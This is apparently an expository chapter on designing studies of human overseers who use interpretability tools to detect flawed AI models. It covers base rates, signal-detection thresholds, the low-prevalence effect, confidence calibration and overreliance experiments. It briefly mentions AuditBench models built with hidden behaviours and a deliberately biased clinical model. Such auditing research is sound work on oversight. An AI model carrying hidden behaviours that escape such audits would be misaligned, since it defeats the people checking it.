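In most studies of flaw detection, at least half of the models are flawed. The 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues had one normal condition and four with something wrong, and their 2022 study compared one kind of sound model with one kind of flawed model. All 56 AuditBench models have a hidden behaviour. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), participants in all three conditions saw a biased model's predictions of who would pass the bar exam, and only the explanations differed.

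Nobody knows what share of the models in ordinary use are flawed, and the answer depends on what counts as a flaw. In other inspection jobs, usually far fewer than half of the cases contain a target. For example, screening in North America finds breast cancer in only three or four of every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. When flaws are rarer, a larger share of flags are false alarms even if the overseer judges each model the same way, and rarity can also change how people judge.

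### How many flags are right

The base rate, b, is the share of all the models examined that are flawed. Bayes' rule combines it with the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F to give the probability that a flagged model really is flawed:

P(flawed, given a flag) = b·H / [b·H + (1 − b)·F]

The numerator is the share of all models that are flawed and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are sound but flagged by mistake. The table applies the rule to the overseer with no tool, with tool A (which only made her more willing to flag models), and with tool B (which made her better at telling flawed models from sound ones).

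| | H and F | Flags that are right, half of models flawed | Flags that are right, 2% flawed | Flags per 1,000 models, 2% flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No tool** | 0.60 and 0.20 | 75% | 5.8% | 12 right, 196 wrong |
| **Tool A** | 0.80 and 0.40 | 67% | 3.9% | 16 right, 392 wrong |
| **Tool B** | 0.80 and 0.20 | 80% | 7.5% | 16 right, 196 wrong |

When 2% of models are flawed, she raises about 12 false alarms for every flaw she catches, even with tool B. For half of her flags to be right, her hit rate would have to be 49 times her false-alarm rate, so if she still caught 80% of the flawed models, she could flag only 1.6% of the sound ones.

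Accuracy is almost useless as a measure when only 2% of models are flawed. Tool B raises her accuracy from 70% to 80% when half the models are flawed, but the same improvement in her ability raises it only from 79.6% to 80.0% when 2% are. In the 2% case, she could score 98% by passing every model without examining it. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* gives a similar example, in which 90% of fingerprint pairs match and a novice who always answers "same" is right 90% of the time.

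### The best threshold

How readily an overseer should flag models depends on the base rate of flaws and on the loss from each kind of mistake. Suppose a miss causes a loss of M, a false alarm causes a loss of A, and correct verdicts cause no loss. By the same reasoning as for release decisions, she should flag a model with probability p of being flawed when p/(1 − p) is greater than A/M.

Bayes' rule also gives these odds:

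p/(1 − p) = [b/(1 − b)] × LR

LR is the evidence's likelihood ratio, for flawed against sound models. She should therefore flag the model when LR is greater than

β = [(1 − b)/b] × (A/M)

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) gives a more general version in which correct verdicts also have values.

If the bell curves for flawed and sound models have equal widths, LR is 1 at the midpoint between them, and its natural logarithm rises by d′ with each standard deviation towards the flawed side. The best criterion is therefore:

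c = ln(β) / d′

Suppose misses and false alarms are equally bad. If half the models are flawed, β is 1 and the best threshold is at the midpoint (c = 0). If 2% are flawed, β is 49. Our overseer has a d′ of about 1.10 without a tool, so her best c is then 3.9/1.10, or about 3.5. At that threshold she would flag only about one in a thousand flawed models. This maximises her accuracy, because her evidence is so weak that even a suspicious-looking model is probably sound, but it makes her useless as an overseer.

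If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, that exactly offsets the base rate. β is 1 again, the best threshold returns to the midpoint, and she catches about 71% of the flawed models while flagging 29% of the sound ones.

When half the models are flawed, tool A is worth using if a miss is worse than a false alarm. When 2% are flawed, a miss has to be more than 49 times as bad as a false alarm. Tool B is better than no tool at any base rate, because it catches more flaws without adding false alarms.

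### Why a study has to state the costs

If researchers don't say how bad it is to miss a flawed model compared with flagging a sound one, participants have to decide for themselves, and their thresholds for flagging a model will partly reflect those opinions. Paying a fixed amount for every correct verdict doesn't solve this problem, because it makes both mistakes equally costly. If 2% of the models in a test are flawed, participants could earn 98% of the maximum by passing every model.

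Researchers can instead set payments so that the best threshold in the test is the same as at work. Suppose that 2% of models at work are flawed and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so that β is 49/10, or 4.9. In a test with half the models flawed, participants should lose 4.9 times as much for a false alarm as for a miss. The larger penalty for false alarms compensates for flaws being so much more common in the test, even though misses are worse at work.

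Payments can change people's behavior somewhat, but they won't make people follow the formula exactly. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewards reduced people's tendency to miss rare targets.

### The low-prevalence effect

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, a tendency known as the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with a visual search task. When they reduced the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of the targets instead of 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

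A 2007 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues separates ability from threshold, which those miss rates don't. People searched simulated X-rays of luggage for guns and knives. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) reports that misses rose considerably when the share of bags with weapons fell from 50% to 2%, mainly because people's thresholds rose.

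Very common targets have the opposite effect. Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* describes another simulated baggage search, in which 98% of the bags contained a target. People raised more false alarms because they needed less evidence to decide that a bag contained one. For the same reason, overseers could seem too quick to report flaws in a study where nearly every model is flawed.

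*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared people's performance when 1% to 30% of displays contained a target with their performance when 40% to 60% did. People's thresholds for reporting a target were higher when targets were rare, by an average of 1.80 standard deviations of their scores. Sensitivity differed by only 0.13, which could be due to chance. The true shift in thresholds may be smaller, because shifts tended to be larger in small studies and the researchers could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. But such bias probably couldn't explain all of so large a difference.

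People also search less thoroughly when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they look at fewer objects before moving on. An overseer who has found nothing wrong with the last 30 models might likewise check fewer heatmaps for the next one.

A particular kind of flaw can be much rarer than flaws in general. In a smartphone game about airport security, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. These hit rates don't show whether players were less able to detect the rare items or had a higher threshold for reporting them, and some of the rare items may have been harder to see.

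### Radiologists and fingerprint examiners

Experts at work miss rare targets too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half of the added mammograms showed cancer, but the researchers added them so slowly that only about 1% of all the mammograms the radiologists read in that period showed it. The radiologists learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file an abnormal report. Nine months after this part of the study ended, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session.

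The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. False alarms were less common in the clinic (20%, against 27% in the laboratory), though that difference could be due to chance.

These rates imply that c was +0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, so the threshold was 0.44 higher when cancer was rare. They also imply that d′ was lower in the clinic (1.37) than in the laboratory (1.79). Only one radiologist read each test case in the clinic, so chance could explain the difference in d′, but the study doesn't rule out a real loss of sensitivity.

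The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the base rate. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the extra misses, because radiologists should take more care with patients they believe are real. Time pressure in the clinic could still have contributed.

In a fingerprint study, the rarity of matches affected people's judgments only when they received feedback. Growns and Kukucka (2021), in *The prevalence effect in fingerprint identification*, had 287 people judge 100 pairs of prints, of which 10%, 50% or 90% matched. Half the participants were told after every pair whether they were right. They missed more matches when matches were rare and made more false alarms when matches were common, mostly because their threshold for calling a pair a match shifted, rather than their sensitivity.

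In a follow-up, *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022) tested forensic science students and untrained people, and gave them all feedback. Participants wrongly declared a match for 45% of the non-matching pairs when half the pairs matched, and for 70% when 90% matched. The share of real matches they missed fell from 29% to 13%. Their threshold for declaring a match (c) fell from −0.24 to −0.90, while their sensitivity did not change significantly. The students were better at the task, but their thresholds moved by about as much as those of the untrained participants.

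### What feedback and bursts of frequent targets do

Lyu and colleagues tested the role of feedback by asking people whether coloured dots were blue. Partway through, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 10%. People who received feedback became less willing to call an ambiguous dot blue, while people without it became more willing. Sensitivity stayed about the same in both conditions.

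The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice how often they answer "no" and compensate by answering "yes" more often. People with feedback learn that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they become stricter. In visual search, though, withholding feedback usually reduces the low-prevalence effect without reversing it. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that gave feedback after every display.

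Overseers of AI models seldom learn quickly whether they were right, so it is hard to predict whether their thresholds would rise or fall if flaws were rare. A study that gives participants the answer after every model could make their thresholds stricter than they would be at work.

Well-timed feedback can also make people less strict. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the effect, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. People found more of the rare targets only when short bursts of frequent targets with feedback interrupted long periods without feedback. False alarms also rose, as one would expect if the bursts lowered people's thresholds.

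*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes an experiment in which people searched for rare letters, with extra trials mixed in that contained known targets and gave feedback. The extra trials led people to miss fewer targets, but the benefit depended on how often the same letter had appeared in them. If this holds for AI models, occasionally showing overseers test models that rely on hospital tags might help them detect reliance on other tags but not on a blurred background.

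### How shifting thresholds weaken evidence

A flag from an overseer with a low threshold is weaker evidence than one from an overseer with a high threshold. William Thompson makes this argument about fingerprints in a 2023 article, *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*. He measures the value of an examiner's identification by its likelihood ratio, which is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate (H/F) if a match is the signal.

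Thompson fitted two bell curves to the results of the FBI fingerprint study. At the threshold the examiners used, an identification had a ratio of about 500. Lowering the threshold by about a quarter of a standard deviation halves the ratio, and lowering it by about one standard deviation reduces the ratio to 39. The ratio falls because the hit rate is already high and can't rise much, while the false-alarm rate starts near zero and grows many times over. For our overseer, tool A lowers the ratio from 3 to 2.

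A fingerprint examiner might lower her threshold for declaring a match after hearing that the suspect has confessed. The confession makes a declared match more likely to be correct, but it doesn't make the prints more similar. If jurors hear about both the confession and the match, they may count the confession twice without knowing it. Similarly, an overseer who hears that a model's developers are worried about it might flag the model on weaker evidence than usual. If the overseer reports to a committee that already knows about the worries, the committee may count them twice.

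A high threshold isn't always best. Thompson also built a simple model of a court in which a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal. The strictest threshold he tried gave the best overall results when 10% of suspects were guilty, but the most lenient did when 90% were. Some researchers have therefore suggested that outside information can make examiners' decisions more accurate.

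Thompson replies that examiners usually hear only what the police and prosecutors tell them, and that a lower threshold puts every innocent suspect at greater risk. In AI oversight, someone who decides alone whether to release a model should consider the base rate and the consequences of a wrong decision. An overseer who reports to someone else can describe the strength of the evidence and let that person combine it with what they already know.

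### Choosing a base rate for a study

The most realistic test would have the same proportion of flawed models as ordinary work, but this is rarely practical. To include 20 flawed models at a base rate of 2%, researchers would need 1,000 models. An overseer taking ten minutes on each would need about 167 hours. Realistic rates are more feasible when people check single outputs that take a few seconds each.

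Researchers can test people on an enriched sample, which has a larger share of flawed models than they would see in ordinary work. They can then combine the measured hit and false-alarm rates with the real base rate, using Bayes' rule, to estimate how likely a flagged model is to be flawed in ordinary work. This corrects for the larger share of flawed models but assumes that people would use the same threshold for flagging a model at work.

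Suppose an overseer with tool B catches 80% of flawed models and flags 20% of sound ones in an enriched test. If 2% of the models she sees at work are flawed, the correction predicts that 7.5% of her flags there will be right. But if her threshold at work is higher by 0.44, as the radiologists' was, she will catch 66% of flawed models and flag 10% of sound ones, and about 12% of her flags will be right. The correction would therefore overestimate the share of flawed models she catches and underestimate the share of her flags that are right.

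Graded ratings help because readers aren't limited to the threshold the overseer happened to use in the test. A sample enriched with flawed models is also a reasonable way to compare d′ with and without an interpretability output, since rarity seems to affect sensitivity much less than thresholds. But the evidence for this comes mostly from picture searches, and overseers who spend less time on each model when flaws are rare might lose some of the output's benefit.

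To test whether this happens, researchers could randomly assign people to tests in which 50%, 20% or 5% of the models are flawed, with and without the output, and check whether the output raises d′ by the same amount at each rate. Each person should see only one rate, because *How one block of trials influences the next* reports that the base rate and feedback in one set of cases affect decisions about the next. A person in the 5% group who judges 40 models would see only two flawed ones on average, so the researchers would need many people to estimate the hit rate.

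Researchers must also decide whether to tell participants the base rate of flaws. Participants who aren't told will guess, and volunteers for a study about flawed models will probably expect many flawed models. Telling everyone the average rate gives them the same starting point and lets researchers compare each person's threshold for calling a model flawed with the best threshold for that rate. The drawback is that people who oversee models in practice seldom know the rate.

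Researchers should tell people with and without the interpretability output the same thing about how common flaws are. Otherwise, people who receive a tool for finding flaws may assume that there are more flaws to find, and flag more models for that reason alone.

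## Measuring overconfidence and misplaced reliance

The base rate of flaws also affects how confident an overseer should be in her flags. Without a tool, 75% of our overseer's flags are right in a test where half the models are flawed, but only 5.8% are right at work, where 2% are flawed. If she is 75% sure of every flag in both, her confidence is accurate in the test and far too high at work. A study that records only verdicts would not detect this, or an interpretability output that makes people more confident without making them right more often.

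### Scoring confidence

Researchers can ask participants after each verdict how likely the verdict is to be right, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. They don't need this question if they already ask how likely the model is to be flawed, because a participant who answers 20% and passes the model is 80% sure of her verdict. Researchers can also use the answers about flaws to plot the ROC curve.

Overconfidence is a person's average confidence minus the share of their verdicts that are right. An overseer who is 85% sure on average and right 70% of the time is overconfident by 15 percentage points. A negative result means the person is underconfident.

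An average can hide where the overconfidence lies. Suppose she judged 40 models and stated one of two levels of confidence each time.

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **95%** | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| **75%** | 20 | 13 | 65% |

A calibration curve plots the share of verdicts that are correct at each level of stated confidence. If a person's confidence is accurate, the curve follows the diagonal. Her curve falls below it, by 20 percentage points when she is most confident and by 10 when she is less confident. With 20 verdicts at each level, chance could easily shift either result by 10 percentage points, so researchers usually need to pool many people's verdicts to draw a useful curve.

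The Brier score combines confidence and correctness into one number:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated confidence as a fraction, and o is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A right verdict at 95% confidence adds 0.0025 to the total before averaging, while a wrong one adds 0.9025. Her score is 0.23, which is worse than the 0.21 she would have scored by stating the same 70% confidence for every verdict, but better than the 0.25 she would have scored by always stating 50%.

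The Brier score is a sensible basis for paying participants because they get the best expected score by stating the confidence they really have. But the score also improves when their verdicts become more accurate. A tool that raised accuracy from 70% to 90% and confidence from 70% to 100% would improve the score from 0.21 to 0.10 (lower is better), even though it made participants overconfident by ten percentage points. Researchers should therefore report overconfidence separately.

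### Confidence on right and wrong verdicts

Someone who reports 70% confidence in every verdict and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but her ratings don't help anyone decide which verdicts to check again. *The future of metacognition research* distinguishes the general tendency to give high or low ratings from the ability to give higher ratings to right answers than to wrong ones.

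A simple measure of this ability is average confidence on right verdicts minus average confidence on wrong ones. In the table above, the overseer averages 85.7% when she is right and 83.3% when she is wrong, so her confidence barely distinguishes the two. The most affected AI overseer in Chen and colleagues' restaurant study had the same problem.

This difference depends partly on how hard the task is, which makes it awkward for comparing people with and without a tool. Maniscalco and Lau proposed a measure called meta-d′ to deal with this. *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types* defines it as the d′ that a person with ideal insight into their own verdicts would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the person's actual d′ gives the M-ratio:

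M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

If our overseer has a d′ of 1.09 and a meta-d′ of 0.55, her M-ratio is about 0.5, so her confidence reflects only about half of the information behind her verdicts. A ratio of 1 would mean that her confidence reflects all of that information. According to *Metacognitive insight into cognitive performance in Huntington's disease gene carriers*, a ratio above 1 implies that the person had additional information when rating their confidence, for example because they noticed a slip after answering.

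These measures need a lot of data. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 of them. Rahnev altered 2% of people's confidence ratings, lowering them for right answers and raising them for wrong ones, and checked how far each measure fell. The average fall was about a third of the measures' ordinary fluctuation with 50 answers at a time, and about as large as the fluctuation with 400. Most of the measures also gave inconsistent results when the same people retook a test. An M-ratio from 40 verdicts is therefore a poor way to decide which overseers know their own limits, though averages over large groups may still be useful.

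### A tool that raises only confidence

Suppose the overseer gave her confidence ratings while using an interpretability tool, and that without it she gives the same 40 verdicts but says 80% where she said 95%, and 60% where she said 75%. Her average confidence without the tool is 70%, which matches her accuracy. The tool raised her overconfidence from 0 to 15 points, but it didn't change her verdicts, her d′ of 1.09, her criterion, or the 2.4-point gap in confidence between her right and wrong verdicts.

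This overconfidence can do damage. Suppose her company orders a second review whenever she is less than 70% sure. Without the tool, 20 of the 40 models get a second review, including 7 of the 12 she judged wrongly. With the tool, she is always at least 75% sure, so no model gets a second review and all 12 mistakes stand. A committee that reads her reports would also trust her verdicts too much.

Lukassen and colleagues found that language models became more confident but no more accurate when they read explanations of electricity forecasts. The human studies below mostly measure whether participants accept an AI's advice, which depends on how confident they are in the advice and in their own judgment.

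### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Overreliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. For an overseer checking individual outputs, overreliance is a miss and underreliance is a false alarm.

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers of medical AI to make their models' logic as transparent as possible, so that clinicians can review it. In a 2023 study in the medical journal JAMA, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians can detect a biased model this way. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

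Each clinician saw up to nine cases of acute respiratory failure, with the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, the clinician judged how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, explains that accuracy was the share of all these judgements that were correct.

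Two cases had no AI predictions and served as a baseline. Six came with predictions, three from a standard AI model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biases, in which the model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. The model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. A clinician who understood such a heatmap had a good reason to ignore the prediction.

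| What clinicians saw | Change from baseline, in percentage points | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | | 73.0% |
| **Standard model, predictions only** | +2.9 | 75.9% |
| **Standard model with heatmaps** | +4.4 | 77.4% |
| **Biased model, predictions only** | −11.3 | 61.7% |
| **Biased model with heatmaps** | −9.1 | 63.9% |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate (before rounding) than those who didn't. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the heatmaps may have helped somewhat, but they almost certainly didn't undo the full 11.3-point loss. With the standard model, heatmaps also raised accuracy by 1.5 points. If the heatmaps had specifically helped clinicians detect the bias, we would expect a much larger gain with the biased model than with the standard one.

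Jabbour points out that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A clinician who sees a highlighted collarbone still has to infer that the model is using the patient's age. We also can't tell from the results how many clinicians noticed something odd, because accuracy measures only the diagnosis. Someone could have seen that the heatmap was in the wrong place and still been swayed by the prediction. Asking clinicians whether each prediction seemed trustworthy, and why, would have distinguished those who didn't notice a problem from those who noticed one but didn't act on it.

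The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result with ordinary predictions. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's predictions, then with heatmaps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions, but the further rise to 88.5% with heatmaps could be due to chance.

A system can withhold doubtful predictions instead of explaining them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians who made treatment decisions. They were right 55% of the time when they saw inaccurate predictions and 62% when the system withheld them, but this difference could be due to chance. Withholding predictions also raised the rate of false negatives, though only among clinicians who hadn't used AI in their practice. A system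 can withhold only the predictions it can identify as doubtful, so this is a weak defence against a bias that nobody has noticed.

### Explanations that increase agreement with right and wrong advice

When an AI is much more accurate than the people it advises, an explanation can raise their accuracy simply by making them agree with the AI more often, as in the hotel-review study by Lai and Tan. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier experiments of this kind in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and found that, in every one they tabulated, the AI alone would have outperformed the people it was helping.

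The study therefore used tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered reasoning questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions. Participants could earn a bonus for getting more than 90% of the reviews right, which they couldn't do by copying the AI. The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its stated confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words or a short written argument. Each group had about 100 people.

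For beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words supporting the recommendation were right 88% of the time. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over the comparison group in any task. For beer reviews and test questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In signal detection terms, they raised their threshold for rejecting the AI's advice.

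For book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues think this may be because most people could see those mistakes without help, and learned from the feedback after each review to rely on the AI less. This fits the idea that explanations are most dangerous when the AI's errors aren't obvious.

Bansal and colleagues found that better explanations didn't solve the problem. One of the researchers chose the most convincing phrases by hand, and the system showed phrases for both answers when the AI was unsure. For beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw these explanations found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its recommendation and confidence, but the explanations didn't make participants more accurate. The researchers conclude that explanations should inform people rather than convince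 them, for example by making it easy to see when the AI's reasoning is wrong.

### Asking for a first judgement

Agreement is an imperfect measure of reliance, because someone who agrees with an AI might have given the same answer without it. To measure its influence, researchers can ask for a judgement before and after people see the advice. For numerical estimates, they can then calculate the weight of advice:

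weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the person's first estimate, u₂ is their final one and m is the model's prediction. If someone first values an apartment at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million, the weight is 0.5. The weight is 0 if they ignore the prediction and 1 if they adopt it.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used this measure in a third apartment-price experiment, with about 1,000 new participants. Everyone estimated the prices of all 12 apartments before learning that they would have a model's help. There was no clear difference between the weight people gave to predictions from the simplest formula, with its coefficients shown, and from a more complex formula, with its coefficients hidden.

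In the two earlier experiments, people who saw the coefficients were worse at correcting the price of the apartment with three bathrooms, but this time they weren't. One explanation is that estimating the price themselves made people notice the odd layout before the coefficients could distract them. Another is that they saw their own first estimate on the screen at the end, whereas earlier participants saw their guess of what the model would predict. Either way, asking for a first judgement can remove the problem that a study is trying to measure. If overseers at work see the interpretability output immediately, at least some participants should too.

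The first experiment also shows why researchers shouldn't treat stated confidence as a measure of reliance. People who saw the simplest formula's coefficients were a quarter of a point more confident in its predictions, on a five-point scale, than people with the complex hidden formula, but they followed it no more closely. The difference in confidence was not significant in the repeat. On the real apartment with an unusual layout, where people most needed to question the model, those who had a model's help made worse estimates than those who had none, so they relied on it too much.

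### When explanations reduce overreliance

Despite these results, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations can help. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right. If checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many will do neither and accept the answer. In reading-comprehension studies, for instance, reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as answering the question.

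Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the prediction that explanations help when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. When the maze was easy, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without explanations. When it was harder, those with explanations accepted fewer wrong answers. Making the explanations easier to understand increased the benefit, and paying more for correct answers also reduced overreliance. In the last study, people placed a higher financial value on explanations that were easier to understand or that came with harder mazes.

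The maze studies are good evidence that overreliance isn't inevitable, but mazes are an unusually favourable case because anyone can check a route by tracing it. An overseer can check a written readout's claims about the input almost as easily, but not its claims about the model's hidden reasoning. How hard a heatmap is to check depends on how much the overseer already knows about the task. An experiment could vary the effort of checking, for example by giving some overseers a readout with links to the passages it describes and others the same readout without links.

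Researchers can also force people to think, for example by making them wait before seeing the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such methods made people accept fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. People performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. Counting only the wrong answers people accepted would have made these methods look successful, as it would for any tool that makes people more suspicious.

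### Whether people read the explanations

An explanation can't help people who don't read it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* after realising that participants in their study had often spent little time on the explanations.

The 283 participants predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. For each student, participants saw the student's data, made a first prediction, saw the AI's suggestion and made a final prediction. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. One group saw no explanation. The others saw how much each fact had contributed to the AI's suggestion, shown as highlighting in the data table, as a bar chart or as text.

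In one case, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% didn't follow it. This figure may overstate how often people skip explanations, because the case was the easiest in the set and the AI agreed with the first choice of everyone shown the instruction, so they had little reason to read on. Some may also have read the instruction and decided not to give an answer they knew was wrong.

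Across all cases, participants spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. This is an efficient way to use advice, but it makes shared mistakes hard to catch, because an overseer who makes the same error as the AI is unlikely to look closely at the explanation that could reveal it.

When the AI disagreed with their first choice, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. Text explanations were the most persuasive, though they contained the same information as the bar chart and the highlighting. Among people with no experience of AI, those who saw text switched to right answers 76.7% of the time and to wrong ones 73.3% of the time. If we treat switching to a right answer as a hit and switching to a wrong one as a false alarm, d′ is about 0.1 for this group and 0.4 for all participants.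 People who saw text also spent four times as long on their final choice as people with no explanation, so time spent with an output is not evidence that people are evaluating it well.

Spillner and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, and the comparisons between small groups are only descriptive. Still, participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestions, so the suggestions helped even though the explanations did little to help participants tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

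### The feeling of understanding

People tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work, a tendency psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Someone may feel sure they understand a zip until they have to explain it step by step. In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for this illusion in explainable AI by showing people without technical training how much each factor had contributed to individual predictions. Participants rated their own understanding lower after the researchers tested it.

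Like the experiment by Baer and colleagues, this is a reason not to rely on participants' own reports of whether an output helped them understand a model.

Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared self-ratings with test results in *PatchLens*, a study of a tool that lets beginners inspect a language model. PatchLens shows the words closest to the model's internal state at each position in a text and each layer of the model. Users can drag a state from one text into another and see whether the output changes. For example, moving a state from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum can change the model's answer from Rome to Paris.

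The researchers randomly assigned people without AI training to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to how language models are built. The final analysis included 61 people. After using their tool, they answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text, then rated from 1 to 5 how well they could explain each of nine topics.

| | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
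|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers** | 57% | 67% |
| **Average self-rating** | 3.45 of 5 | 3.30 of 5 |
| **Self-rating minus test score, both on a scale of 0 to 100** | +4.8 | −10.5 |

The PatchLens group answered fewer questions correctly but rated its understanding slightly higher. Both differences are uncertain, and the confidence interval for the test scores runs from 2.8 fewer correct answers to 0.3 more. One question also used the word "weights", which the PatchLens tutorial doesn't teach. The last row treats a rating of 3 out of 5 as equal to a score of 50%, but nobody told participants to use the scale that way, so the gap between the groups is more informative than whether either figure is above zero.

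In both groups, people who rated themselves higher overall tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52. But the results don't show whether people knew which topics they had understood, and 15 of the 61 gave all nine topics the same rating. An overseer needs this topic-level knowledge to decide which of her conclusions about a model to check.

The participants were learning about language models, not looking for flaws, so the study can't show whether PatchLens would make an overseer overconfident. They also rated themselves just after a test that may have exposed what they didn't know. To measure the illusion, researchers would need to collect ratings before and after the test from two groups, one with the interpretability output and one without it. They could then compare how far each group's ratings fall.

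## How many participants and how many models

The PatchLens study had 61 people, too few to show which group had learned more. Recruiting more people would help, but a test of flaw detection also needs enough models. Researchers want to know whether an interpretability output would help other overseers find flaws in other models, so both the people and the models in the test are samples.

If 200 participants judge one flawed model and one sound one, the results can show precisely how well people tell those two models apart. But they provide almost no evidence about other pairs, because the flaw may be unusually obvious or the sound model's heatmaps unusually odd. Several of the experiments described so far have this weakness. All 27 students in the husky study judged the same classifier, and all 240 participants in Sixt and colleagues' main study judged the same network.

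### The same mistake in psychology

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark pointed out that language researchers were making this mistake. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people remember one kind of word better than another. She gives everyone the same 20 words of each kind, averages each person's scores, and runs a test that allows only for differences between people. A significant result means that other people would probably show the same difference on those 40 words, but not that it would hold for other words, since a few memorable ones could have produced it.

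Psychologists call this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, because the test treats the words as fixed, as if they were the only words of interest. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) trace Clark's argument to earlier work by Coleman. They explain that there are too many possible words and sentences to list, so researchers have to treat words as a sample too. A model can also be flawed in too many ways to list, so the flaws in a study have to be treated as a sample as well.

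Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with no real effect and found that, in extreme cases, tests that ignore one of the two samples (people or test items) gave at least ten times as many false positives as intended. A test meant to give a false positive 5% of the time would then give one at least half the time. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, suspect that this mistake explains many failures to replicate psychological results. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends using new test items as well as new people when repeating such an experiment. A team repeating an interpretability study should likewise train new models instead of reusing the original ones.

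### What one overseer's verdicts can show

The standard error of d′ measures how much d′ would vary by chance if the same person judged other models of the same kind. Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, give the usual approximation, which Gourevitch and Galanter devised in 1967:

SE² ≈ H(1 − H) / [n₁ · φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [n₀ · φ(z(F))²]

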